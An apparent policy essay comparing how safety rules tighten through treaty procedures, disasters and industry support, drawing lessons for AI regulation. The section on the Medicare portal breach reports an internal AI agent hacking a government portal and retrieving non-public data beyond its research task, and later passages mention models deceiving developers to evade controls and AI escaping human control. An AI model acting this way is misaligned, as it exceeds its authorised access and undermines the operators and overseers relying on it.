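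In practice the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The possibility of a vote may still have encouraged agreement, since a country that expects to lose has a reason to settle, but it is hard to know how much. A government that dislikes an adjustment can avoid it only by leaving the protocol and facing the limits on trade with outsiders.

Adjustments apply only to chemicals the protocol already lists. To add a new one, the parties have to amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. By 2018 the parties had adjusted the protocol at seven meetings and amended it at five.

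### From a 50 percent cut to zero

The 1987 schedule for industrialised countries froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by 50 percent from mid-1998. The last cut would take effect automatically unless a two-thirds majority, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. The parties to the protocol could adjust the limit, but it would have tightened even if they had done nothing after 1987.

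In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC consumption by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996.

| Schedule agreed in | Allowed in 1995 | Allowed in 1997 | Allowed in 1999 | Allowed in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 1990 | 50% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| 1992 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Percentages of 1986 consumption, for industrialised countries. From 1996, the parties could still allow uses they agreed were essential.)

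From 1995 to 2000, the original schedule would have let a country use a total of about four times its 1986 CFC consumption. The 1990 schedule reduced that total to about one and a half times 1986 consumption, and the 1992 schedule reduced it to a quarter of 1986 consumption. The limit on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, tightened from a freeze in the 1987 text to a phase-out by 1994. Developing countries had about ten more years to comply with the CFC limits.

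### What the adjustment clause contributed

The parties also had other reasons to tighten the controls. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but researchers were still arguing about its cause when governments signed the protocol. By 1988 scientists had strong evidence that CFCs were responsible and had also found ozone losses over populated northern latitudes. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had dropped its opposition to a phase-out.

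The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. In 1990 governments created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, which helped persuade China and India to join.

With all this in its favour, a CFC phase-out would probably have happened without the adjustment clause. The London meeting gives a rough idea of what the clause added, because the parties adopted both an adjustment and an amendment there under the same pressures. The adjustment, which set the 2000 date for CFCs, took effect in March 1991. The amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride and another solvent, took effect in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it. The clause therefore made the 2000 date binding about 17 months sooner and on every party at once, but it doesn't explain why governments wanted a phase-out.

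The regular assessments may have mattered as much as the voting rule, since they gave every government the same evidence at a known date. To tighten a limit, the parties needed an assessment and enough agreement among themselves, whereas OSHA had to prove in court that its old chemical limits were unsafe.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could not use the clause to restrict hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), because the protocol did not list them. HFCs replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Two island states proposed adding them in 2009, but some large developing countries resisted, and the parties did not agree until 2016, when they adopted the Kigali Amendment. It took effect in 2019 and requires countries that ratify it to cut their HFC use by 80 to 85 percent over the following decades. Now that HFCs are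 on the list, the parties can speed up those cuts by adjustment.

An AI rule with a similar procedure could quickly lower the accepted risk from a danger it already covers, but it would need a second procedure to cover new dangers quickly.

### How the Paris cycle works

Under the Paris Agreement, each country decides what to promise. The parties aim to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Every five years, each party has to submit a pledge, called a "nationally determined contribution" (NDC). The Agreement uses "shall" for the duty to submit a pledge, but only "will" for the expectation that each pledge goes beyond the last. No other country can reject a weak pledge, and there is no penalty for missing a target. Many poorer countries make part of their pledge conditional on outside help, usually money.

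The parties also carry out a global stocktake every five years, comparing their collective progress with the temperature goals. The first ended in 2023 at the COP28 climate conference in Dubai, where governments agreed to move away from fossil fuels. Countries are supposed to use the results when they prepare their next pledges, but the parties can't use a stocktake to assign an emissions cut to any particular country.

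A pledge can go beyond the last one without requiring the country to cut emissions any faster. Suppose a country emits 100 units in 2020 and promises to reach 80 by 2030, a cut of 2 units a year. It then promises 75 by 2035. The new target is lower, so it counts as progress, but the country would cut only 1 unit a year after 2030.

Some targets are also so loose that countries will meet them anyway. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, report that Turkey and Russia were on course to cut emissions faster than they had pledged, while Britain and Canada were likely to fall short. The pledges are therefore a poor measure of which countries are doing the most.

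### The 2025–2026 pledges

New pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, and about 95 percent of countries missed the deadline. By September only 64 parties had submitted or announced one. Many more followed as the COP30 conference approached, including 53 in November, and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) counted 128 by the end of the year. *The new NDCs for 2035*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, counted only pledges with an emissions target for 2035. It found 104 by the end of March 2026, out of 180 parties with an active pledge. New pledges reached a total of 167 on 18 November 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for that month's COP31 conference. The fixed cycle got most governments to submit a pledge, though late.

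It did much less to strengthen the pledges. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates each year how much the world would warm by 2100 if governments kept their pledges. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put this at 2.3 to 2.5°C, down from 2.6 to 2.8°C a year earlier. But changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of that 0.3°C improvement, and the coming US withdrawal from the Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. That leaves about 0.1°C from new pledges and policies everywhere else.

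In October 2026 the estimate went back up. UNEP's new figures are 2.6°C if countries deliver their pledges in full and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*. Some of the increase comes from the US withdrawal, which took effect on 27 January 2026 (Climate Resource, 2026). *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by the policy research group Climate Action Tracker, finds that removing the US targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C. A new method can change the estimate by as much as it moved in either year, so neither the fall in 2025 nor the rise in 2026 is strong evidence that the pledges got better or worse.

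In late October 2026 the UN's climate secretariat published a synthesis of pledges from 154 countries that produce 71 percent of global emissions. Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that these pledges would bring global emissions 6 percent below their 2019 level by 2035, or 9 percent if countries also met their conditional targets. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60 percent, and staying below 2°C about 37 percent. The UN's previous estimate was a 10 percent cut, but it included the United States and relied on modelling for the many countries that had not yet submitted a pledge.

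UNEP's figures look more encouraging, with a cut of 11 to 15 percent by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Most of the difference arises because UNEP measures from 2025 rather than 2019. Emissions have grown by about 0.8 percent a year since 2016, or about 5 percent between 2019 and 2025, so a 6 percent cut from the 2019 level is a cut of about 10 or 11 percent from the 2025 level.

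The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that the annual cuts in the new round of pledges were "not significantly higher" than in the revised pledges that countries made around the 2021 Glasgow conference. But its estimates of energy-related carbon dioxide show slower cuts in the new round. The last column of the table shows the total cut each rate would produce over the 11 years from 2024 to 2035.

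| Trend or set of pledges | Annual change | Total change over 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trend since 2010 | +1.1% | +13% |
| Pledges submitted in 2016 | +0.6% | +7% |
| Revised pledges around Glasgow, 2021 | −1% | −10% |
| New pledges | +0.4% | +4% |
| New pledges, with conditional targets | −0.3% | −3% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the new round because the new figures leave out commitments the United States has abandoned. But the problem extends beyond the United States. Developing economies' new pledges imply that their energy emissions will grow by 2.6 percent a year, hardly less than the 2.7 percent implied by their previous round. Advanced economies' pledges imply a cut of 5.5 percent a year.

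UNDP takes a more favourable view and calls the new pledges "stronger than ever", citing wider coverage of the economy and more concrete plans for implementation. Some countries did improve the form of their targets. Nigeria, for example, used to promise cuts relative to a forecast of growing emissions, and now promises to bring emissions 32.2 percent below their 2018 level by 2035. Such improvements could make stricter targets easier to check later. But the UN system helped countries prepare 61 of the 128 pledges that UNDP counted, so UNDP is partly judging the UN's own work. Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under the 2030 and 2035 targets did not change, and its researchers conclude that the round closed without meaningfully improving the outlook.

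In November 2026 governments at COP31 in Antalya also failed to agree on a broader pact. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. These conferences work by consensus, so governments that want a stronger text can block a weak one, but then there is no new text. The existing pledges continue whether or not a new text is agreed.

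### Why the two treaties got different results

| | Montreal adjustment | Paris pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | All parties together, by a two-thirds vote if necessary | Each country for itself |
| Evidence | Expert assessments at least every four years | A stocktake of collective progress every five years |
| Who has to follow a stricter decision | Every party | Only the country that made the pledge |
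| If nobody acts | Existing limits and scheduled cuts continue | Existing pledges continue until their target dates |
| If a country leaves | It faces limits on trade in the controlled chemicals | It gives a year's notice, with no trade penalty |

Montreal dealt with a much easier problem than Paris, so its better results can't be credited to its design alone. A small number of companies made CFCs, and substitutes were on the way, whereas fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. Climate negotiators also weren't free to adopt Montreal's rules. The United States never ratified the binding targets of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and large emitters would probably have refused to join Paris if other countries could outvote them on energy policy.

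The Kigali Amendment is a slightly better comparison because HFCs are greenhouse gases. Less than a year after adopting the Paris Agreement, many of the same governments accepted binding cuts in HFCs. So they were willing to bind themselves on some greenhouse gases when those gases had a narrow set of uses and a working treaty already existed.

AI companies that set their own safety thresholds and promise to raise them over time are using a system much closer to the Paris one. A company could keep that promise every year and still fall behind if the danger from its models grew faster than its thresholds.

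### Whether Paris improved on the earlier path

Defenders of the Paris Agreement can reply that today's outlook should be compared with the path the world was on before 2015, and by that standard it has improved a lot.

| Source of the estimate | Expected warming around 2015 | Latest estimate | Basis of the latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP | Just below 4°C | 2.8°C | Current policies |
| Climate Action Tracker | 3.6°C | 2.7°C | Current policies |
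| UNFCCC draft text | More than 4°C in some projections | 2.6°C | Full delivery of pledges |

The draft text prepared for COP31 overstates progress under the Agreement, because it compares earlier projections with one that assumes every government keeps its promises. Comparing projections based on the policies in place then and now is fairer, and still shows an improvement of about 1°C. PBL's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025) gives a lower starting point of 3 to 3.5°C, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but none of these sources contradicts the finding that projections improved. Niklas Höhne of Climate Action Tracker said in 2025, when the group's estimate was 2.6°C, that "our analysis shows that the Paris Agreement works".

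It is harder to say how much of this to credit to the Paris Agreement. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints part of UNEP's summary, reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that there is evidence of climate policies reducing emissions. Cheap solar panels would have lowered the projections even without a treaty, but government subsidies and targets helped make them cheap, and the Agreement probably contributed to some of those policies.

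The five-yearly pledge cycle alone can't explain when the warming outlook improved. Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under current policies has stayed at 2.6 or 2.7°C since 2021, and its researchers describe collective climate action as essentially stalled for five years. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came in the Agreement's first six years, although governments had the same cycle throughout.

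## Disasters as causes of stricter rules

Most safety rules have no fixed timetable for revision, unlike Paris Agreement pledges, which governments revise every five years. A common explanation of how safety rules get stricter is that a disaster forces governments to act. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call this explanation a commonplace among scholars of regulation. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, quote their complaint that it "remains virtually unexamined in empirical and historical analyses".

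A trigger event is a disaster, scandal or near miss that puts a rule's weakness on the political agenda. For it to result in a better rule, four things have to happen:

1. The event exposes a weakness in the existing rule.
2. Politicians and the public pay attention.
3. Somebody has a reform ready, or can write one quickly, and it passes.
4. The reform deals with what went wrong.

### From attention to reform

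Attention is the easiest of these to get. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. These events could also mobilise interest groups, but some groups tried to widen the issue while others tried to contain it.

Public attention to a disaster often does not lead to reform. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of American school shootings, which get heavy coverage but seldom change policy, partly because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Research it reviews suggests that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for reform. More often, several events reveal the same problem, and reformers have to act before the public loses interest.

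Advocates of stricter rules need something to propose after a disaster. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare on Birkland's work compare what witnesses told Congress about earthquakes and hurricanes. At hearings about a particular earthquake, witnesses mostly discussed disaster relief, but at other earthquake hearings they discussed the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. At hurricane hearings they always discussed relief. Congress seems to have had less to pass after a hurricane because fewer people were pressing for prevention between storms.

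Balleisen and colleagues suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have produced significant regulatory change. That claim is debatable for Katrina, since Congress reorganised federal emergency management afterwards. But as DeLeo and colleagues point out, a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned anything, and many such laws just send more money to existing programmes.

Rules can also tighten without a disaster. Balleisen and colleagues cite the 1990 programme that capped sulphur dioxide emissions from American power plants. The EU's cuts to diesel emission limits are another example.

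Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists conditions that distinguish significant change from cosmetic change, including the amount of harm, clear villains and victims, a feeling that it could happen here, repeated events, and a government already invested in a reform that opponents had blocked. The process often takes a decade or more. The list is sensible, but the research project behind it mostly covered disasters that were followed by regulation, so it can't show how often disasters lead to reform.

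### American drug law before 1938

The US Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government act against adulterated or misbranded medicines, but nobody had to test a medicine before selling it. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on misbranding did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress partly closed this gap by banning claims that were both false and fraudulent. The maker of Banbar, a weed extract that diabetics took instead of insulin, was tried under this provision and acquitted.

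In 1933 FDA officials and a few outside lawyers drafted a replacement. One of the lawyers, David Cavers, later wrote in his history of the bill, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. Food, drug and publishing interests knew this too, so they worked to weaken the bill in a fight that lasted five years.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a valuable new treatment for infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the product killed 71 adults and 34 children.

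*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining Elixir Sulfanilamide. They could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

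### What the 1937 deaths changed

According to the FDA's own history, public outcry reshaped the bill's drug provisions and pushed the bill through Congress. Cavers's account supports the first claim better than the second.

After the deaths, Senator Royal Copeland, the bill's sponsor, introduced a separate measure requiring companies to get a government finding on safety before selling a new drug. It passed the Senate without debate, and Congress put a similar provision into the main bill. The 1933 drafters had not proposed a licensing system because their task was to revise the law within its existing administrative framework. Cavers later judged that a more ambitious bill would have been politically impracticable, and conceded that even the original bill might not have prevented the deaths. The disaster thus made possible a stronger requirement than the reformers had proposed.

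The disaster had much less effect on the rest of the bill. In March 1938 Congress gave control of food and drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as many manufacturers wanted, although the FDA had the scientific staff to judge the claims. In June apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residues, won a provision that made the new rules easier to challenge in court, but Congress softened it before passing the law. Ballentine says most of the arguments had been resolved by 1937, which is hard to reconcile with these disputes.

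The public outcry was also limited. Newspapers and radio stations warned people about the elixir, but Cavers found that the New York Times had put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate gallery. Five months after the law passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Cavers was not a neutral observer, but as a campaigner for the bill he had little reason to understate public interest in it.

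Earlier injuries from other drugs had not led to a new law. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol had caused deaths and blindness, and that cinchophen, a rheumatism remedy, had caused fatal liver damage. The victims of Elixir Sulfanilamide were probably harder to ignore because a single company's product killed about 100 people, many of them children, within weeks.

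The weak 1906 law helped in the emergency because it had created a force of inspectors with some power to seize drugs. It also helped the reform, because enforcing it had taught FDA officials where the gaps were, and they supplied most of the ideas for the 1933 bill. This is good evidence that a weak first requirement can help build a stronger one, although in this case that took 32 years.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

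*New Rules for New Drugs* explains that under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug after submitting safety data unless the FDA objected. An early article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, says that nobody really supervised the tests, including tests on people.

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects, mainly in Europe and Australia. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up the American application by asking for more data. She had also asked about reports of nerve damage, so a later Cato Institute article goes too far in arguing that FDA reviewers had no reason to suspect the drug's dangers at the time. But the delay protected Americans partly because people elsewhere were harmed first, and doctors in Germany and Australia discovered the link to birth defects.

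The United States mostly avoided the thalidomide disaster, but it still helped pass the Drug Amendments of 1962. The bill was already before Congress and had grown out of Senator Estes Kefauver's inquiry into the drug industry, which began with prices. Under the new law, companies had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve it before sale. Previously, a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not object.

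Thalidomide caused birth defects, so requiring proof that drugs work did not address the cause of the disaster. Congress passed the efficacy requirement because it was in the bill that was ready. The requirement also changed less than it seems, because the FDA already weighed a drug's benefits when judging its safety. Insulin, for example, is dangerous, but its benefits justify the risk.

The Cato Institute says it knows of no published study showing that drugs are safer now than they were then. The lack of such a study is weak evidence against the law, because the new rules applied to all new drugs at once and left no comparison group. The approval requirement was clearly relevant to safety, since it stopped drugs from reaching patients just because a reviewer had run out of time.

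### Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea restarted a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the British government accepted them all.

Regulations in 1992 required the operator of each offshore installation, including existing platforms, to write a safety case. An installation could not operate unless the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, accepted its safety case. The government had already transferred responsibility for offshore safety to this regulator from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production.

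Cullen modelled the offshore safety case on a weaker onshore requirement. Since 1984 Britain had required hazardous onshore plants to submit written safety reports, but the regulator did not formally accept or reject them. That is close to the weakest version of an AI safety-case requirement, in which reviewers can only comment. The disaster helped produce a stronger version of the onshore duty for offshore installations.

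It is hard to tell how much safer this made the platforms. Britain has had no offshore disaster on the same scale since, but even if such disasters happened at random about once every 20 years, there would be an 18 percent chance of going 34 years without one.

The American response to Deepwater Horizon was weaker and less stable. On 20 April 2010, a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the rig, killing eleven people and leaking oil for 87 days. A presidential commission recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case, but the United States did not adopt it. The Interior Department broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and regulated safety, and issued some new drilling rules within six months.

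Regulators did not issue the main rule on well control until April 2016. It set stricter requirements for blowout preventers, the valve assemblies that seal a well in an emergency, and for monitoring wells from shore. In 2019 the Trump administration loosened parts of the rule. For example, outside firms that checked the equipment would no longer need government approval. The offshore safety bureau said it had left about four-fifths of the provisions unchanged. In 2023 the Biden administration tightened some requirements again.

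In 2014 Balleisen asked whether Deepwater Horizon had led only to "limited/cosmetic change". The change does seem limited, but the 2016 rule was more than cosmetic, since it addressed equipment that had failed and most of the rule survived the 2019 revision.

Both disasters had clear victims and a prominent inquiry, so those conditions can't explain the difference. Britain had a domestic model ready and a government willing to adopt the inquiry's whole programme. In the United States, officials could tighten the well-control rule without a new act of Congress, but their successors could loosen it the same way.

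### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

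Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the disclosure based largely on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and government staff noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

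The government therefore received its first notice 83 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Under Birkland's definition, policymakers and the public learn of a focusing event at almost the same time. In this case, a company knew about the event for weeks before either did. If OpenAI had not checked its old runs, or had kept quiet, there might have been no trigger event.

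The government responded quickly, and by 25 September it was considering laws that would make breach reporting mandatory and could start in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)). *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had since revealed comparable incidents outside Australia.

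On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. This does not commit it to mandatory reporting, because the recommendation on that is only to "consider" it. But ministers also announced plans of their own, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duty to notify the government of incidents rapidly | Proposed, with a bill planned for 2027 |
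| AI safety regulator that can enforce penalties | Proposed |
| Independent safety assessments of models | Proposed |
| Crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model | Option under study |
| Stronger security protocols at OpenAI | Company measure, outlined to parliament in October |

White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologized and presented the measures. Australia had not enacted a new law in response to the breach. The company's measures came sooner, but OpenAI can change them itself.

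The proposals fit the problem fairly well. A reporting duty would address the late disclosure. The government is also considering a duty to maintain security controls at every stage of development, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A rule that applied only to publicly released models would have missed this agent. However, Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the breach would have violated the proposed laws.

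Elsewhere, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already required developers to report certain incidents, but Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that most of the triggers apply only after harm has occurred. SB 53, for instance, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so a similar law would probably not have required OpenAI to report it. The exception in SB 53 is that developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt.

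The Medicare breach meets some of the conditions on Balleisen's list: there was an obvious company to blame, the target was a familiar public service, and similar incidents followed. But there were no injured people to keep the issue in the news. The American drug law passed about eight months after the elixir deaths, and an equally fast Australian law would pass around May 2027. A reporting duty looks likely, because the failure was easy to understand and the remedy is fairly cheap, but the criminal offence is much less certain.

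### When the first disaster is irreversible

All of these reforms came after events that society could recover from. FDA inspectors and others retrieved about 98 percent of the elixir. At the same number of deaths per gallon, the whole batch would have killed more than 4,000 people. American legislators could learn from thalidomide because most of its victims were in other countries. If an AI system permanently escaped human control worldwide, no unaffected country would be left to learn from it.

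Even if most serious incidents are recoverable, waiting for several of them can be dangerous. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of being irreversible. A government that tightens its rules after one incident runs a 5 percent risk of irreversible harm. If it needs three incidents, the risk is about 14 percent, and if ten happen while it debates and drafts the new rule, the risk is about 40 percent. The 5 percent figure is invented, but the risk grows with each incident, so a response that takes a decade could be too slow even if it eventually produces a good law.

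This is a strong objection to relying on disasters, but smaller incidents can still be useful. A near miss helped pass the 1962 law, and the British safety case shows the value of having a model ready. For AI, a weak safety-case requirement could be that model. It would help if its supporters drafted the stronger version before the first serious incident, including how reviewers could reject a case.

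Governments also have to hear about near misses. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, and countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. Gomez and colleagues propose similar rules for AI, which would require an immediate report if a developer lost control of a model or a model's weights were stolen, even if no one had been hurt. When they tried their framework on ten incidents, it excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though it has a separate test for near misses.

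## Established firms that support stricter rules

Rules can also tighten because the companies they cover ask for it. DuPont eventually supported a phase-out of its own CFCs, and Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that put American cigarettes under FDA regulation. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable its own future models could become. When a company that could probably have blocked a rule supports it instead, the rule is much easier to pass, but the company may also shape it to suit itself.

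### Three accounts of why firms want rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Governments can do things for firms that firms can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so railways had the most to lose in states where the average rail haul was short. Those states set lower limits, even after allowing for road quality and the number of trucks on farms.

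Stigler's general claim is too strong, as an otherwise admiring ProMarket essay points out. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and noticed that politics often favours small firms. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8 percent.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a rule can benefit one firm at the expense of others in the same industry. A large firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by enough more. The rivals then produce less and the price goes up. If the large firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by roughly:

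rise in price = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − s) × εₛ))

Here s is the large firm's market share, ε measures how strongly customers react to price, and εₛ measures how strongly rivals' output responds to price. Suppose a rule adds $10 to the cost of each unit that rivals make, the large firm has 60 percent of the market, ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 2. The price rises by about $6.15, so the large firm gains from the rule if its own average cost rises by less than that. If customers are four times as sensitive to price, the price rises by only $2.86.

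Also in 1983, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* described alliances between people who want the same rule for different reasons. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they sell illegal alcohol when the bars are shut. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and was surprised that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of costly ones.

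| Account | Who gains | What it suggests about a later, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler | The regulated industry | The industry opposes it unless it keeps out newcomers |
| Salop and Scheffman | A firm that can comply more cheaply than its rivals | The firm supports it while rivals' costs rise enough more than its own |
| Yandle | A commercial group and a moral one | The alliance splits if the campaigners want more than the firms can profit from |

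### A fixed cost for a large and a small firm

Suppose a safety law requires staff, audits and documents that cost every firm $10 million a year, regardless of size. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in sales, but 20 percent for one with $50 million. The smaller firm would probably have to close or sell itself.

The large firm also pays $10 million, so it gains only if it wins enough business from firms that leave. At a profit margin of 20 percent, it needs $50 million in extra sales to break even, which equals the total sales of one such competitor. If ten of them leave and it wins a quarter of their sales, it earns an extra $25 million before subtracting the $10 million.

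The formula above does not apply to this example because a fixed cost doesn't make each unit more expensive to produce. Competitors that survive therefore have no immediate reason to charge more. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional models dealt with variable costs.

A rule that hurts small firms may still be worth having. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman makes this point about drug approval and the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. Legislators can also exempt small firms. California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a firm with $50 million in revenue would avoid most of the cost.

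### DuPont and CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. DuPont thought the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions, but promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. After the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against further limits. By the early 1980s it had wound down its research on substitutes.

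In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs, but not a phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over populated northern latitudes. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

DuPont's substitutes, market share and legal position can hardly have changed in those 20 days, so the new evidence best explains the timing of the phase-out. Scientific evidence explains the company's change in 1986 less well, because scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole. DuPont then faced the possibility that the United States would restrict CFCs alone and leave European producers free to keep selling them, whereas an international limit would bind everyone.

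Maxwell and Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont had a commercial reason to favour regulation of CFCs, because it would create a market for substitutes, which cost more and which few customers would buy voluntarily. The argument is plausible, especially since CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of the company's revenue. But DuPont had to share the new market with its British competitor ICI, which began making the main substitute for refrigerators at about the same time.

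It is harder to tell whether fear of liability drove DuPont's decision, because there is little direct evidence. DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence against them was good enough, so carrying on would have made it harder to defend itself if people with skin cancer sued. Most likely, substitutes made a phase-out affordable and the 1988 findings led DuPont to commit to one. Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit fits badly, because DuPont had resisted regulation of CFCs for more than a decade.

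### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, which sold about half of all American cigarettes at the time, supported the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health group, also supported it, so the law is a good example of Yandle's alliance. Opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market, but newer ones needed FDA authorisation, often by showing "substantial equivalence" to an older product, a phrase also used in the medical device law. The Act also restricted advertising, which new brands rely on more than Marlboro does.

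Philip Morris did not gain the predicted monopoly. It still had about half of the cigarette market ten years later, although the Act may have kept its share from falling. The first products that the FDA cleared as substantially equivalent, in 2013, belonged to Lorillard, a competitor that had opposed the Act.

The law had a much larger effect on e-cigarettes. The FDA extended it to them in 2016 and later rejected applications for hundreds of thousands of flavoured products, mostly from small companies. By the end of 2024, every e-cigarette it had authorised belonged to a large tobacco company, though unauthorised disposable products, mostly from China, still took a large share of sales. Philip Morris's parent company eventually benefited because it had bought one of the authorised brands. This benefit is unlikely to have been its motive for backing the law, because e-cigarettes had barely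 reached the United States at the time.

### What a company means by supporting regulation

A company that says it supports regulation might accept almost any rule, want a rule stricter than its current practice, or want its current practice to become the standard. These positions affect later tightening very differently.

Suppose a leading company already works at 5 on the earlier strictness scale from 0 to 10, and its competitors work at 2. A rule at 5 costs the leader almost nothing and improves safety by making the others catch up. But if a reformer later proposes 7, the leader would also have to pay to comply. If it has enough influence to act as the veto player, and the existing rule is exactly what it wants, the bargaining model predicts no change.

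A company may also support a weak rule to avoid a stronger one. If several states are about to adopt strict requirements, a weaker national rule that overrides them would loosen what companies would otherwise face, yet the company can still truthfully say it asked for regulation. Whether a company supports regulation is therefore less informative than what it would have to change under its preferred rule and who could later tighten that rule without its consent.

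### AI companies on state and federal bills

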